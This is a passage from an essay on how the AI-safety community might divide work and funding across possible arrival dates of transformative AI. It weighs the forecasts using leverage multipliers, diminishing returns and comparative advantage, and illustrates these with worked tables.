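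The 29% and 54% are weak evidence. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two hurdles. Taylor calls the numbers for those hurdles "illegible guesses", and MacAskill reports particularly low confidence in the final one. Both say they might have reached the opposite answer on another day. The adjustment also depends on caring mostly about near-perfect futures. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in reasonable freedom would see much less difference between the dates, and could give more weight to the years when takeover risk is easiest to reduce.

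### Planning by when the important decisions come

Some of the most important decisions about AI may come before its forecast arrival date and others after it, so that date is an awkward deadline for planning. For example, a choice about how to use superintelligence could matter enormously but come years after the forecast date. *Timelines to what?*, a newsletter essay by tlevin in Multiplier, proposes estimating when people will make the important decisions, then adjusting for how much one's own work could influence them.

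Ryan Greenblatt estimated in a conversation that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. At the time, he forecast about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028, so he expected many of the decisions to come some time after the technology. To account for leverage, tlevin multiplies the first period by 3 and the last by one third. The table also shows how the result changes with milder multipliers (1.5, 1, 1 and two thirds) and with more of the important decisions before 2029.

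| Period | Importance | Multiplier | Published result | Illustration: milder multipliers | Illustration: 30% of importance before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% | 65% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 28% | 8% |

The last column matters because Greenblatt made his estimates before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Mowshowitz found many people reconsidering their forecasts after it. Anyone who now expects more of the important decisions to come before 2029 would need to start from a figure above 15%.

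tlevin tests the method on someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more useful, until its effect ends after 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the options tie: seven ordinary years are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the value. Using a range of arrival dates instead puts the degree slightly ahead.

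With Greenblatt's figures, working straight away covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance. Studying first misses the 15 points before 2029 but multiplies the other 45 by 1.4, for a total of 63. The multipliers then raise the 15 points to 45, which brings working straight away to 90 and leaves studying first at 63, so the student should go straight to work. The degree would have to more than double the value of each later year to be the better choice.

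The answer depends on the multiplier for the years before 2029. Any value above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice, so the student need not believe in a multiplier of 3, but does need some reason to think that early work is more than a fifth more effective. Multiplier acknowledges that the basis for the numbers is weak, since tlevin adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey and says they may be "totally wrong". The calculation also assumes that the student achieves nothing while studying.

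A less obvious problem is that the multiplier of 3 is too high for part of the 15%. The multiplier applies only if AI arrives early, but the 15% covers a period of years, whenever AI arrives. If AI takes until 2040, some decisions made in 2027 will still matter, but the work done on them will not have been unusually well targeted.

A degree is also a mild case, since it is useful in many kinds of future. Multiplier gives a lower rating to research meant only for a late arrival of transformative AI, because researchers have to guess what AI and the companies building it will be like by then.

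### An illustration with three scenarios

Todd gives 40% to the fast scenario, 30% to the medium one and 30% to everything else, treated here as the long scenario. The leverage figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose first that a year of work does twice as much good in the fast scenario as in the medium one, and 0.7 times as much in the long one:

- Fast: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- Medium: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30
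- Long: 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21

Dividing each by the total of 1.31 gives weights of 61%, 23% and 16%, which might suit an experienced alignment researcher. Under MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of the future's value, a leverage of 2 means the researcher can cut takeover risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much if AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in 2035.

If leverage is instead 0.7, 1 and 1.5, which might suit a student or someone trying to improve a future without a takeover, the weights become 27%, 29% and 44%. With the same forecast, the fast scenario falls from well over half the total to the smallest share. To get the same 27% with the first set of leverage figures, Todd would have to lower his probability for the fast scenario from 40% to about 14%. Planners who agree about dates can therefore have good reasons for very different priorities.

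If every extra pound did as much good as the one before, all the money should go to the scenario with the highest weight. Splitting the budget makes sense only because returns diminish, and splitting it in proportion to the weights is best only if returns are logarithmic. Each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, so going from £1 million to £2 million achieves as much as going from £10 million to £20 million. The good done by the next pound spent on a scenario is then proportional to the scenario's weight divided by the amount already spent on it. Spending in proportion to the weights makes this ratio equal for every scenario, so moving money between them can't increase the total benefit.

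| Illustration: how returns diminish | Budget for fast, medium and long with leverage of 2, 1 and 0.7 | Budget with leverage of 0.7, 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| They do not diminish | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Quadrupling spending doubles the benefit | 83%, 12%, 6% | 21%, 24%, 55% |
| Each doubling adds the same benefit | 61%, 23%, 16% | 27%, 29%, 44% |
| Each doubling halves what remains to be gained | 47%, 29%, 24% | 30%, 31%, 38% |

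(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The second row uses the same assumption as the donor's reserve in the previous section. The last row suits a problem with a few very good projects and little else to fund, since more money quickly stops helping once those projects are funded. The faster returns diminish, the less the leverage figures matter, so a funder who doubts those figures has less reason to worry.

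### Early opportunities expire

The calculations so far assume that people divide their effort only once. But work aimed at arrival in 2028 has to happen before 2028, whereas if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, everyone can turn to later scenarios. This is a strong argument for putting more of the next few years' effort into early arrival than its weight alone would justify.

Consider a workforce of constant size that has three years to prepare for early arrival. If AI has not arrived by then, it has six more years to prepare for late arrival. Returns are logarithmic, and work meant for one case is useless in the other. The best share of the first three years to spend on early arrival is:

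share = w × (g + 2) / g, up to a maximum of 100%

Here w is the weight of early arrival, and g is how much more a year of preparation for late arrival achieves if people do it now instead of after the first three years. The table uses the two fast-scenario weights from the illustration above.

| Value of starting late-arrival work now (g) | Share for early arrival if its weight is 27% | Share if its weight is 61% |
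|---|---|---|
| The same as later | 82% | 100% |
| Twice as much | 54% | 100% |
| Five times as much | 38% | 85% |

Even people who give early arrival only 27% of the weight should spend most of the next three years preparing for it if work on the other scenario can wait. The case is stronger if the workforce is going to grow, because more people will be available to do that work later.

Some work can't wait, however. An international agreement may need many rounds of negotiation, and a movement grows through its existing members. Delaney warns that such work takes years because its steps must happen in order, and that nobody can rush it at the end. Ord makes the same point in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), where he returns to the town beside a volcano. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there is no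 time to build anything. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the eruption is ten years away, it will have wasted time it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava.

The argument from expiry is also much stronger for time than for money. Nobody can save an hour of work from 2027 and use it in 2032, so a researcher who spends 2027 on early arrival gives up only the late-arrival work they could have done that year. Money can be saved, so a funder who spends a pound on early arrival in 2027 will not have it later if AI does not come early. This is another reason for MacAskill and Taylor's split, in which people who can act now should lean towards early arrival and funders should keep some money in reserve.

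The model also assumes that people could work just as effectively after a wrong guess about timing. If three years of emergency work left half of them exhausted or discredited, the remaining six years would be worth half as much, and starting now to prepare for late arrival would be more valuable.

### Individual plans and the community's plan

A community should prepare for every plausible arrival date, but each member doesn't have to. Suppose that in a year one person could produce 10 units of useful work on early arrival or 2 on late arrival, and another could produce 2 on early arrival or 6 on late. If both split their time equally, together they produce 6 units for early arrival and 4 for late. If each works only on the scenario they are better at, they produce 10 and 6.

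A person's position matters at least as much as their skill. Delaney thinks people at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and school students on later dates, even if they all share the same forecast. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* says that outsiders without much money, reputation or expertise "just won't have that much leverage over what happens" if AGI is three years away. Such a person's leverage in the fast scenario might be 0.2, which would reduce that scenario's weight to 0.08, well below the medium scenario's 0.30.

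Ord thinks people often choose badly here because they are trying to avoid regret. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI makes obsolete will feel like a "chump", but they may still have made the right decision if the project could have done enough good to justify the risk.

The best use of extra effort also depends on what other people are already doing. Suppose the weights are 61%, 23% and 16%, returns are logarithmic, and the field currently spends 75% of its money on the fast scenario, 15% on the medium one and 10% on the long one. The next pound would then do nearly twice as much good in either of the slower scenarios as in the fast one, even though the fast scenario deserves most of the total. With the same weights, an official in a government that has done nothing about early arrival would do more good by working on the fast scenario. Ord thinks governments give far too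 little attention to early arrival.

### When a hedge becomes a bet

Hedging against early arrival means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if it happens. In his Forethought essay, Ord strongly recommends this to governments and academics. He thinks people who already work on AI risk also hedge this way, and may have gone beyond hedging to "actively betting" on early arrival. Tsvi goes further in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, arguing that efforts to reduce existential risk fairly strongly overemphasise plans for AGI within ten years.

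Multiplier expresses less concern, since tlevin suspects the field's present division of effort may be close to the leverage-adjusted figures. None of these sources cites a count of who is working on what. Delaney suggests that someone make one, which would probably help settle this disagreement sooner than another round of forecasts would.

A community can put all its effort into one scenario without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose 1,000 people all give early arrival a weight of 61% and the other two scenarios 23% and 16%. If each person sensibly works on the scenario with the highest weight, nobody will work on the other two. News of faster progress makes this more likely, because everyone reads it at the same time.

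Funders are best placed to prevent this, because they can see many projects at once and can pay people to work on a scenario that others have abandoned. For example, they could guarantee ten years of salary to a small group working on international agreements, provided its members don't switch to emergency work each time a forecast changes. The group would look badly timed in 2027 if the early forecasts proved right, but in 2035 it might be one of the few with the experience to use an opportunity created by mass unemployment or a change of government.
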